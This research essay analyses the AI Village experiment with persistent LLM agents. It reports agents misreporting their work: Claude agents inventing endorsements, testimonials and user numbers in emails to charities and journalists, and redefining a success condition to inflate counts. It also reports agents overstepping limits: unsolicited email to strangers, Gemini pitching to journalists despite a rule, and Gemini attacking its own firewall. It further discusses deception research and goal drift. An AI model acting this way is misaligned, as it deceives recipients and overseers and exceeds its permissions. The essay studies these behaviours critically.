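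Repetition may also have played a part. Gemini posted hundreds of nearly identical messages about waiting, and once wrote, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." One of the agents helping it in June thought that repeating "the watch is unbroken" was keeping it "tethered to a story". Each repetition of a phrase could make another more likely within a session, as may have happened with GPT-4o's pauses, and memory would then carry the phrase into the next session.

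The best explanation combines several of these. The model tends to blame its tools, which produces false diagnoses, and memory makes later diagnoses more likely and more elaborate. On this explanation, Gemini's beliefs drifted from a broken button to an intelligent adversary. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* likewise argues that agents with memory accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, which may change their effective alignment. An agent could come to attack its own firewall because of what it had written about its computer, even if its values hadn't changed.

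Sage's *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* compares the Village with a 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, many of which had impossible tasks. It lists Gemini's spirals as a notable example of goal drift and suggests that being a persistent agent is itself an "impossible task" for Gemini. It also reports that a deeper analysis concluded that despair had pushed the model into misalignment, meaning conduct its operators did not want.

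The post links to this analysis but doesn't explain its method or which actions counted as misaligned, and the events don't fully support the causal claim. Gemini first believed that its computer was broken, and both the despair and the unwanted conduct could have followed from that belief. It tried to dismantle the firewall in June 2026, when it sounded more like a commander under siege than an agent in despair. In July 2025, when its language was most desperate, it did little worse than publish a request for help.

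Researchers could test whether despair matters by giving copies of the model the same list of supposed bugs, worded neutrally for one group and despairingly for the other. If only the second group quit or took risks with their computers, the despairing language would have an effect of its own. If both groups did, the false belief would be enough to cause the behavior.

### The missing fresh copy

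Tekofsky left open whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern, and nobody appears to have published a test of this. Gemini 3 Pro is a poor substitute, because it is a different model and joined a chat that already contained Gemini 2.5 Pro's bug reports. Kozobarich and Horwitz showed their essay to a Gemini model and asked whether anything resonated. It answered that in the right context it would "probably" be a "Bug Czar" too, but it had just read a long description of Geminis behaving that way.

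A proper test would use many copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same awkward task, such as listing a T-shirt on Printful. Some would start with an empty memory, some with Gemini's memory from just before the manifesto, and some with that memory but with every supposed bug deleted. If the copies with empty memories blamed the software as often as the others, the habit would come from the model. If only the copies with the full memory wrote about an adversary, the accumulated notes would have caused the escalation. Each copy would need to work alone so that it couldn't pick up the belief from another.

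Researchers could do a rougher check with the existing record, since Sage had made more than 1,427 hours of Gemini's activity available by July 2026. They could sample its failed clicks, use the screenshots to identify the misclicks, and calculate the share that Gemini blamed on the software. If memory was driving the belief, that share should rise as the bug reports accumulated and fall after the corrections of July 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. If the share was high in Gemini's first weeks and hardly changed afterwards, its tendency to blame the software stayed the same and only its explanations became more elaborate.

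## False claims in the Claude agents' emails

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to report that things were broken when they worked. The Claude agents more often reported successes that had not happened. Until autumn 2025, the readers of these reports were mostly other agents and the Village's viewers. Then two village goals gave the agents a reason to email strangers.

By AI Village's count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

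### How a refusal became an endorsement

The agents sent their first emails on 28 October 2025, while working on the goal of reducing global poverty. They had planned to promote Claude Opus 4.1's version of their benefits website on Reddit. AI Digest records that Reddit blocked them, so Gemini 2.5 Pro told everyone to email charities instead. Only Heifer International sent more than an automatic reply. Two of its staff wrote back separately, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

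Sonnet 4.5 took Heifer's refusal as good news. It reasoned that Heifer had engaged with the email and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. By the next day, the agents were citing Heifer in follow-up emails to other charities.

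The claim grew over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the site's loading speed, although o3 had run that test. It also once claimed that Heifer's senior director had tested the tool. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made much the same claims and added that Heifer saw potential for addiction recovery programmes. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, but it also misrepresented Heifer's reply and made up endorsements.

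Opus 4.1 is the most informative case because it had received a refusal itself and understood it correctly. It first mixed that refusal with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", and eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". AI Village checked Opus 4.1's memory and found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro with its list of threads, Opus 4.1 had lost nothing in consolidation. It had the correct fact in every prompt and still wrote the opposite, so a better memory would not have prevented the error.

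AI Digest's published summary of the poverty goal, written by another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also contains the error. It states that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", the unsupported inference that started the chain of false claims. The copy may have taken this from the transcript or made the same mistake again.

### The puzzle game

The agents sent most of their remaining emails from 10 to 14 November, while promoting a daily word puzzle they had built. This time nobody had misread a refusal, so they had no false claim to copy. AI Village found that most of them started out accurately and began inventing things after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that "many teachers are already using it". Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 invented things from the start, telling the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for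 years".

Haiku 4.5 claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Haiku had been emailing the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations, and the claim probably came from that. If so, Haiku described organisations it had emailed as users of the game, much as the agents had done with Heifer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only reasoning for its invented numbers was a short phrase about using growth metrics "to demonstrate relevance". This suggests that many of the false claims came from imitating the form of promotional emails. Such emails usually include testimonials and user numbers, and a model that has learned this may make them up when it has no real ones.

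The agents' reports about the campaign itself were no more reliable. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, also a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeats their claim that all 60 healthcare emails arrived and that 29% of healthcare emails led to a click. The agents had guessed many of these addresses from a pattern, and probably counted an email as delivered if no error message came back. The click rate is also hard to reconcile with their traffic figures. If it applied to all 60 emails, it would mean about 17 visitors, but the agents credited email with only 45–57% of the game's 25 visitors, or 11 to 14 people.

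### Sage's search for stated intent

A false claim is a lie only if the agent making it intends to deceive. On 21 November 2025, AI Village reported that it had not noticed any case, among 16 models, in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. The false emails prompted Sage to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' chain-of-thought reasoning. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that the review had found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

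Tekofsky does not explain how Sage did the review. With 109,000 summaries, a keyword search or a language model probably made the first selection, and the number of cases found would depend on how many that step missed. She also doesn't break down the 64 cases by model, although 19 models had taken part by then, so we can't tell from them whether the Claude agents did this more than others. Some cases may have come from o3, which openly planned to create "synthetic" data when it could not find the real data. That would count as an intent to fabricate, but o3 might not have meant to fool anyone.

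Dividing 64 by 109,000 gives about 0.06%, or one case in 1,700 summaries. This doesn't measure how often the agents lied, because many summaries accompany a click or a scroll, when the agent isn't telling anyone anything. Calculating a rate of lying would require dividing the number of lies by the number of factual claims the agents made, and nobody has counted those.

The 64 cases also exclude any falsehood that the agent did not announce in its reasoning. More than 150 of the 300 emails, which came from a few weeks of one autumn, contained false claims. That is more than twice the number of cases the review found. AI Village found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate behind these emails, but some could still contain deliberate lies, since an agent may not state its intention and a summary may leave it out.

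Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used a similar standard in a study of OpenAI's models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, human judges counted only explicit reasoning about strategic deception, which makes the result a lower bound. Sage's figure is harder to interpret because it could miss lies that the agents didn't mention in their reasoning and still include placeholders that they openly invented. The count rose from no known cases in November to 64 in February because Sage searched more thoroughly, so the rise doesn't mean that agents became more deceptive.

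### The thank-you emails

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes how the agents turned this into an email campaign. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11.

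The agents now carefully checked that their emails had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirming that the number of sent emails had risen, a procedure they called "Law M". But they counted each sent email as an act of kindness. By Christmas Day, a running tally stood at 157 acts, while the only confirmed positive response had come from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents had inflated their success again, this time by replacing Binksmith's condition with one they could meet themselves.

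One email on Christmas Day went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It then needed four sessions to fill in the recipient, subject and text and send the email. Between sessions it reported which fields it had completed. It never asked, in the messages that Willison reproduces, whether Pike would want the email.

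Pike posted it on Bluesky with a profane reply to the people behind such systems, writing, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey called a similar email from Haiku 4.5 about Clojure, his programming language, "sycophantic blather". Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered only "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

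Willison objected to Sage letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without a human reviewing it first. Neither he nor the others who complained were objecting to false claims. Willison argued that AI Village had already missed the point in November, when it wrote about the errors in the agents' emails and joked that the invented addresses had protected people.

### From a ban to an approval tool

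On 26 December, Sage told the agents, in their prompt and in the chat, not to email people who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source software instead. Thirty-seven minutes after announcing the email rule, Binksmith also banned them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub. Binksmith acknowledged, in a response that Willison quotes, that Sage should probably have changed the prompt when the agents started emailing organisations during the poverty goal.

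The agents stopped, wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and built a form where people could ask for help. This shows they could explain what had been wrong once someone told them. But the complaints and the new rules came so close together that it's impossible to tell whether the complaints alone would have stopped the emails.

Sage later introduced the approval tool that slowed the anniversary fundraiser. As Binksmith describes it, an agent submits a message and its recipient, and Sage's staff approve it only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Sage added the tool because agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

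The tool depends on agents choosing to use it. Willison pointed out that an agent with a web browser could sign up for another email account, and Gemini 3.1 Pro pitched its fundraiser to journalists despite the rule. The approval criterion also addresses value more directly than truth. A staff member who read that Heifer had validated a tool would have to find Heifer's reply to learn that the claim was false.

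### Whether the exaggeration grew

The Claude agents had inflated their results long before October 2025. During the merchandise contest that summer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan pointed out that it had done none of this. During the benchmark goal, it claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. Claude Opus 4 built web pages that did nothing, reported success, and claimed to have built features that did not exist.

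Claude Opus 4.1 joined on 18 August, the day a games contest began. During the contest, it claimed to be winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched any tiles. AI Digest's timeline, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, says Opus 4.1 finished the game, perhaps because the timeline relied on the agent's own reports. Opus 4.1 had been in the Village for a week at most, so a long history there can't explain the exaggeration.

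Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October, only six days before the first charity emails, and soon made some of the most inflated claims about Heifer. It may have picked up the habit from the other agents, but models also make false claims without other agents around. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents, none with months of experience, tasks with broken tools or missing files. All of them sometimes hid the problem by guessing, simulating a result or quietly switching to another source, and several made up a file.

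Before October, most goals gave the agents little reason to persuade strangers of anything. Similar problems appeared in September, when one goal had them recruit people for an experiment. Tekofsky reports that Sage had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. Until AI Village read its emails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village, probably partly because people rarely checked what it said. It had already claimed in July to have sent emails that did not exist.

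Exaggeration grew within each campaign. In the puzzle emails, most of the Claude agents became less accurate after five to ten messages. This may be a small example of an agent's own output changing what it does next. An agent that had written that a few teachers might like the game could easily write next that they liked it, and then that they were using it. The lack of replies may also have encouraged bolder claims.

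But the change does not seem to have lasted. Most of the agents began the puzzle campaign with accurate claims, even though they kept their memories of the poverty campaign. If the poverty campaign had taught them to exaggerate, they should have made false claims from the start. Sonnet 4.5 did, so it is a possible exception, but it first misread Heifer before any long run of emails, so its exaggeration looks more like a tendency of the model than something it learned. On this evidence, the agents already tended to exaggerate, and this became visible when they had strangers to persuade and grew stronger during each campaign.

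The pattern also weakens comparisons between agents that sent different numbers of emails. AI Village called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most honest agent so far, partly because the seven emails it sent were truthful. Gemini had spent much of the charity campaign locked out of its email. Most of the Claude agents might also have looked honest if they had stopped after seven puzzle emails.

Tekofsky writes that agents from late 2025 tend to be more truthful than earlier ones. But Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which joined that autumn, were among the worst exaggerators in the emails, so the improvement was uneven at best. A fall in the number of false emails after the December ban would not show that the agents had become more truthful, because they had far fewer chances to send them. A fairer comparison would give each model the same facts and the same 30 strangers to write to, then check the first and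 last emails separately.

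## Whether each model family has a character of its own

Four Claude models exaggerated in the same email campaigns, so the habit probably doesn't come from one agent's history. Sage and regular viewers go further and say each company's models have a character of their own. If they are right, some of what looks like drift in an agent may be a tendency it shares with other models in its family.

In September 2025, Tekofsky called the OpenAI models "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts" and the Claudes "earnest and agreeable work horses". She found Claude 3.7 Sonnet always on task, but wrote that Claude Opus 4 was its own biggest fan and inflated its results at least twofold. She described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the tortured artist. xAI's Grok 4, which had joined only a week earlier, seemed bland to her.

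Tekofsky's review of 2025 divided the agents in the same way. She wrote that Claude agents led on nearly every goal but exaggerated their achievements, OpenAI agents disregarded goals and distracted others, and Gemini agents failed in the most surprising ways. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, emptied its inbox by archiving every email at once. During a chess tournament, it decided that a tired human must be pressing the buttons for it and asked for a volunteer to make themselves a cup of coffee.

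Kozobarich and Horwitz call the two Geminis the Village's "resident tragedians". They describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as a martyred middle manager and Gemini 3 Pro as a soldier who called every task an "Operation" and managing its inbox a "war of attrition". When Binksmith asked the agents to stop pasting large blocks of data into the chat, Gemini 3 Pro recorded the request as an administrative alert. Tekofsky had described the same agent as free of distress. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent can use military language for a routine job and still finish it.

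The OpenAI models are harder to characterize as a family. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, Tekofsky said that successive Opus and Sonnet models were all very similar, and that only Haiku stood out, because it kept urging itself to hurry. She said the GPT models were "all over the place". GPT-4o was sycophantic, o3 came across as manipulative, and the GPT-5 models had much less distinct personalities. The family's reputation for spreadsheets therefore comes mostly from o3 and GPT-5.

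### Later models that don't fit

Claude Opus 5 spent the second half of 2026 disproving mathematical conjectures. AI Digest reports that it labelled some of its results "counts ZERO" when they added nothing to its total, and that it finished with 481 disproofs and 15 retractions. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* calls public self-correction that agent's best trait. In AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the agent admits that its goal of helping all the other agents had shrunk to publishing one agent's poems. These three agents were more candid than the Claudes that told charities their tool was in use around the world.

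A Claude model wrote these summaries, which may make them kinder to Claudes. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models preferred text from their own family. The retractions did happen, though, and other agents prompted many of them. GPT-6.1 Terra once refuted a claim by Opus 5 within a minute, while nobody could check an email to a charity that quickly. So Opus 5 may have the same tendency to exaggerate as its predecessors but have had less opportunity.

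GPT-6.1 Terra is an exception too, because it was a careful reviewer that stayed on task. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had spent months collecting proof that web pages had loaded or failed to load. Terra's checking may come from a similar tendency, applied to a job that needed it.

Other traits have spread from one model family to another. AI Digest describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "tireless implementer" and the agent most likely to report a victory too early, which is what Sage had said of the Claudes. Obsessive record-keeping, once typical of OpenAI's models, also spread. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that agent numbered its short written reflections past 845,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept a ledger of more than 54,000 jobs, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, collected 81,364 "patterns" of wellbeing. From July 2026 Sage was asking each agent to maximise something, which encourages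 counting, but Claude Opus 4.5 had begun numbering its reflections in May.

### What the words in the chat show

*The AI Village in Numbers* (Tekofsky, September 2025) compared the language of the 12 agents that had taken part by then, each of which had run for between 2 and 286 hours.

Tekofsky measured sentiment with VADER, a program that uses a list of words rated by people to calculate how much of a text is positive, negative or neutral. Every agent's writing was mostly neutral and less than 6% negative. She also used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions such as trust, joy and disgust. The agents used positive words most often, followed by words of anticipation and trust. They used few words for joy and almost none for disgust, and Tekofsky later said that they hardly ever expressed surprise.

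To measure lexical diversity, Tekofsky divided the number of different words an agent used by its total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio falls as an agent writes more, because it has to reuse common words, so she plotted it against the amount of text. The agents lay along a smooth curve, except for o3, which used more different words than expected for the amount it wrote. This may reflect a rich vocabulary, but o3 also produced many file names and codes, each of which could count as a new word. Tekofsky doesn't say whether she removed them.

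| Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-4o, then o1 | Grok 4 |
| Negative sentiment | Grok 4 | GPT-4o |
| Words per message | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
| Sentence length | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Slang and filler words | o4-mini, then o1 and o3 | GPT-5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro does not appear in the table. Its negative score was barely above o3's and below Claude Opus 4.1's, even though Gemini had published a plea for help. The score is an average over months, which hides a bad fortnight, and it covers only the group chat, while the plea appeared on another website. Gemini's use of negative words peaked around 15 July 2025. Tekofsky connects the peak to the plea, but Gemini had published the plea six days earlier. Gemini was still reporting bugs in mid-July, and counting words from a list can't distinguish a discouraged agent from one that keeps writing "error" and "failed".

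Tekofsky also noticed that OpenAI models came first on style. GPT-4o was the most cheerful, o3 had the richest vocabulary and GPT-5 was the most formal. She warned that this might be chance, since six of the 12 models were OpenAI's. If every model were equally likely to come first, OpenAI models would lead on all three measures with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

This calculation assumes that the three measures are independent and that Tekofsky chose them in advance, but she noticed the pattern after examining them. If she had looked at eight independent measures, the chance of OpenAI models leading on at least three would be 219/256, or about 86%. A model can also stand out at either end of a scale, as when GPT-5 counts as formal for using the *least* slang. The chance that both the highest and the lowest model come from other companies is 6/12 × 5/11, or about 23%, so an OpenAI model should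 be at one end of a scale about 77% of the time by luck.

The pattern would not show that OpenAI's models share a character even if it were not due to chance. A different OpenAI model leads on each measure, and on slang, OpenAI models have both the highest and lowest scores. Tekofsky acknowledges that the scores don't describe OpenAI's models as a group. She points out that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy and o3 for persuasiveness outside the Village too, which is some evidence that individual models have their own styles.

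### The personality tests

On 22 September 2025, Binksmith asked the agents to spend a week taking personality tests. AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89% for conscientiousness and 84% for agreeableness. On tests in the style of Myers-Briggs, which sorts people into 16 types, both Claudes came out as ENFJ: extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out as ENTJ, which differs only in having thinking in place of feeling, so the test hardly distinguished the hard-working Claudes from the anguished Gemini.

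The agents also took the tests in different ways. Tekofsky said in her interview that the Claudes decided what personality they had and then chose answers to match, which they could do because they knew the tests from training. o3 answered "neutral" to everything, and on one test it skipped the 181 questions by typing a results URL ending in 181 threes. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consulted its memory, reasoning, for instance, that its bugs meant it wasn't always organised.

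GPT-5 scored in the 4th percentile for extraversion and the 99th for emotional stability, so it can't have given neutral answers on every test it took, although Tekofsky said that the OpenAI models all answered neutrally. It later sent one chat message an hour, the fewest of 16 agents that AI Digest compared, which fits its low extraversion score. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, supposedly an extravert, sent only 1.6 an hour.

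Research on language models gives little reason to trust such scores. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reports differ from their behaviour. This might have been because the questionnaires were made for people, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). He gave them to 25 models 30 times each and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The models described themselves consistently each time, but the average correlation between their self-reports and the ratings was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40.

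Claude Opus 4.5 provides an example. In a worksheet that AI Digest dates to the agent's first day, it wrote that it liked making things, but "not because I need to produce output". It went on to number hundreds of thousands of reflections and, in another goal, to automate 75,000 rounds of an arithmetic game in a day. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same worksheet and named the same favourite book, film and YouTube video as Claude Opus 4.5. (The replays of both worksheets carry the date 5 September, months after the agents joined, so fresh copies may have filled them in.)

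Agents may also adjust their self-descriptions to suit a task. In January 2026 they built a quiz that matched people to Village agents, and each agent rated its own personality on several scales. AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!* reports that the ratings had an average similarity above 0.96, too high for the quiz to tell the agents apart. The agents then gave themselves some negative ratings to make their profiles more distinct, and the similarity fell to 0.33, although their personalities had not changed that day.

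In the Village, a self-report can also influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why self-reports and behaviour might agree: a stable property of the model produces both, or the model still has its answers in its prompt when it acts. A Village agent that writes "I am an ENFJ" in its memory will see that line in every later session. The agents did use their test results when they later wrote a story together, assigning chapters according to their supposed strengths. If an agent then behaved as its test predicted, the note in its memory could be the cause.

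### Model, memory and company

An agent's character can come from its model, its accumulated memory, or the other agents around it. When a trait recurs across successive models in a family, that is evidence that it comes from the model, because each new agent starts with an empty memory. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave their first blog essays the same title. But both were in the same village, and every new agent joins a chat where older models from its family are already active, so the other agents' influence could also explain the match. Because there is only one agent per model, Sage can't tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its memory or from the other agents.

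Evidence from outside the Village shows that models do have tendencies of their own. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample drawn from 345,667 records of agents doing benchmark tasks. The sample covered 80 models in 50 kinds of scaffolding. They left out runs with several agents, so the influence of other agents can't explain the results. They measured 318 features of how the agents acted and wrote, adjusted for the task and the scaffolding, and kept the features that were stable within a task, held across tasks and differed between models. Seventy-nine features passed, and these grouped into six traits.

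Some of the results follow company lines. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on "planful", which measures how often an agent states what it will do next, and o3 was among the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro used all-or-nothing words such as "never" and "always" unusually often, which fits its reputation for drama, although this was the least stable of the six traits. But traits also changed within families. The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most "energetic", narrating their work with phrases like "let me check", while Claude Opus 4.8 was among the least. Five of the six traits varied with a model's release date, so it is unsurprising that some later Claude models don't match Sage's early description.

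Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the same small Llama model, each with different further training, and used a word list to count replies that softened a claim. One version softened claims in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself, but in only 16% of its replies to either of two other versions. That gap was larger than any they found between families in a controlled comparison. A family name can therefore mislead, because models that share a base can differ considerably and a single message from a different partner can change how a model writes.

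*Emergence World* (2026) studied larger groups, placing ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same rules, roles and tools, and every agent began with an empty memory. Ten copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 set up a working government and broke no laws. Ten copies of Grok 4.1 Fast turned to violence and arson, and all were dead within four days. The copies of Gemini 3 Flash built elaborate shared stories with little basis in their world, much as Sage's Geminis do. These differences must start with the model, because the starting conditions were otherwise the same. But being surrounded by nine copies of itself also reinforces an agent's habits. In the fifth town, which mixed four models, agents behaved differently from copies of the same model in single-model towns.

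Memory is the least studied of the three, though Tekofsky described one suggestive case. Sage can run side villages, where agents start with empty memories. When Sage asked the models there to open a Twitter account, the Claudes refused on ethical grounds or stopped at a test meant to keep out bots, although Claudes in the main Village had used Twitter since the first fundraiser. Tekofsky said persistent agents sometimes lack objections that fresh ones have, and that she didn't know why.

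If experience had led the agents to drop those objections, that drift would matter for safety. But Sage's staff had helped set up accounts in the main Village, so those agents did not face the same decision. The two groups may also have had different prompts and included different Claude models. A fairer test would compare fresh and experienced copies of one model, and would also give a copy the memory of an agent from another family. If a Claude with o3's notes worked on a spreadsheet and neglected its goal, the notes would matter more than the model family.

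### Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5

A second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in scaffolding based on Claude Code, joined the original in the Village on 26 January 2026. Sage's impression over four months was that the two were about equally competent, but Binksmith gives no scores.

Their habits differed more. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* describes the second copy as the Village's expert in merging code, which it did by typing commands while others clicked through web pages. By mid-March it had averaged 32 computer actions an hour. The original has averaged 117 over its much longer stay, but one command can replace many clicks. The second copy sent more chat messages, 8.2 an hour against 6.1. It also received more tasks than it gave other agents, the reverse of the original.

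In the profile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 concludes that scaffolding built around typed commands produces systematically different behaviour, but a comparison of two agents can't establish that. The original already had two months of memories when the second arrived. GitHub also hid the second copy's contributions from everyone else, so it repeatedly had to ask other agents to resubmit its work, which would lead an agent to send more messages whatever its scaffolding.

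Both copies replaced a worthwhile aim with a count, which is more revealing than their differences. During a contest to find breaking news, the second copy wrote programs that mined the US government's official journal. Within days its total rose from 2,700 stories to more than 400,000, including every notice from 2012. A few months later, the original was announcing milestones for its numbered reflections. The two agents used the same model but had different scaffolding and separate memories, which suggests that the tendency comes from the model.

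The original may have picked up the habit from the second copy, since it could have watched that copy celebrate its totals. Models other than Claude Opus 4.5 have shown the habit too. Claude Opus 4.6 flooded a small blogging site with comments during the anniversary fundraiser, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also automated an arithmetic game to claim thousands of wins. To find out whether two copies of a model are more alike than two different models, Sage would need to run several copies of each model with the same scaffolding, in villages that can't see one another.

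## How changes of model, goal and rules confound comparisons over time

Sage has published at least three claims that the Village's agents change over time. In September 2025, Tekofsky wrote that memory causes "a sort of continuous drift", since each interface error an agent records makes it more likely to blame the interface for its next misclick. In February 2026, she concluded in her review of the previous year that agents had developed "distinct proclivities that overrode explicit instructions over time". After OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, Sage wrote that many Village agents had shown goal drift, most notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

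The memory claim describes a mechanism inside a single agent, while the claim about proclivities groups agents by company. The claim about many agents covers the whole Village, where "goal drift" means that agents stop responding to the village goal, whatever the cause. All three depend on comparing earlier and later behaviour, but Sage rarely kept the agents, the task and the rules the same for long.

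The table lists the main changes, mostly from AI Digest's timeline and its profiles of the agents.

| Date | Agents | Goal | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o start | Charity fundraiser | Two hours a day; visitors can write in the chat |
| 15–24 April | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same | Same |
| 22–23 May | o4-mini replaces GPT-4.1 for a day, then Claude Opus 4 replaces o4-mini | Story and park event | Same |
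| 26 June | Same | Merchandise contest | Chat closes to visitors partway through, or in August |
| 18 July | Same | Benchmark | Three hours a day |
| 18 August | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join | Games contest | Same |
| 8 September | Claude Opus 4 leaves | Human experiment | Same |
| 20–29 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 joins, Grok 4 leaves | Global poverty | Four hours a day |
| 14–30 November | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 join, o3 leaves | Blogging | Same |
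| 26 December | No change that day | Acts of kindness | No unsolicited email |
| 18–19 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 joins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves | Free choice | Same |
| By April | More than a dozen agents | Second fundraiser | Two chat rooms; approval for outreach |
| Early July | DeepSeek-V4-Pro joins | Individual goals | Eight hours a day |

### Changes in who was present

All four original agents had left by the end of February 2026. Of the four agents running in June 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was still there a year later, so a graph of the average agent's behaviour over that year would mostly compare different agents.

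Suppose four agents spend 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of their time off task, an average of 25%. If Sage replaces the first agent with one that is off task 10% of the time, the average falls to 12.5%, although no agent's behavior has changed. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average caused by members joining or leaving.

If the group stays the same size and a share *w* of its members remain, the change in the average splits into two parts:

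change in average = *w* × (change among agents who stayed) + (1 − *w*) × (joiners' average − leavers' average)

In the example, *w* is 3/4 and the agents who stayed did not change, so the whole difference is 1/4 × (10 − 60), or −12.5 percentage points. Only the part for agents who stayed can contain drift.

The average can also fall when every agent that stays gets worse. If the three remaining agents each spend five more percentage points of their time off task, the new average is 16.25%, still well below 25%. A researcher who looked only at averages would report an improvement.

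The Village also grew, and new agents can move the average even if no one leaves. Adding four agents that are each off task 5% of the time to the original four would lower the average from 25% to 15%. When the group's size changes, one can start with the change among the agents who stayed, then add one correction for how much the agents who joined differ from them and another for how much the agents who left did. Each correction is weighted by the share of the group that joined or left.

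Tekofsky writes that Sage retires agents that can't use the tools, such as Grok 4, or that unduly derail others, such as o3, so the agents that leave are not a random sample. According to AI Digest's *Grok 4*, that agent was active for only 166 hours. Removing either agent would make the Village look more reliable the next day. Retiring disruptive agents also limits what researchers can learn about severe drift, because an agent that drifts far enough to disrupt the others may be retired before it leaves a long record.

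This selection probably affects 2025 more than 2026. Binksmith said that by June 2026 Sage had not needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months, and that some agents left only because their developers shut the models down. Old and weak agents therefore accumulated in 2026, which would make later averages look worse.

Comparing only the agents that stayed removes the composition effect, but their behavior may still have changed because of which other agents were around. During a week of building personal websites in October 2025, Grok 4 got stuck for days and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to build Grok's site. Grok left less than two weeks after that goal ended. If Claude then spent more time on its own work, it would most likely be because Grok no longer needed help.

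*Emergence World* shows how much the other agents in a simulated town can affect an agent's survival. All ten agents survived in the all-Claude town and in the all-Gemini town, but only three of ten survived in the town that mixed four models. Each set-up produced broadly the same outcome over several runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the Village, each arrival or departure changes which agents the others interact with.

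### Tasks that mostly ran once

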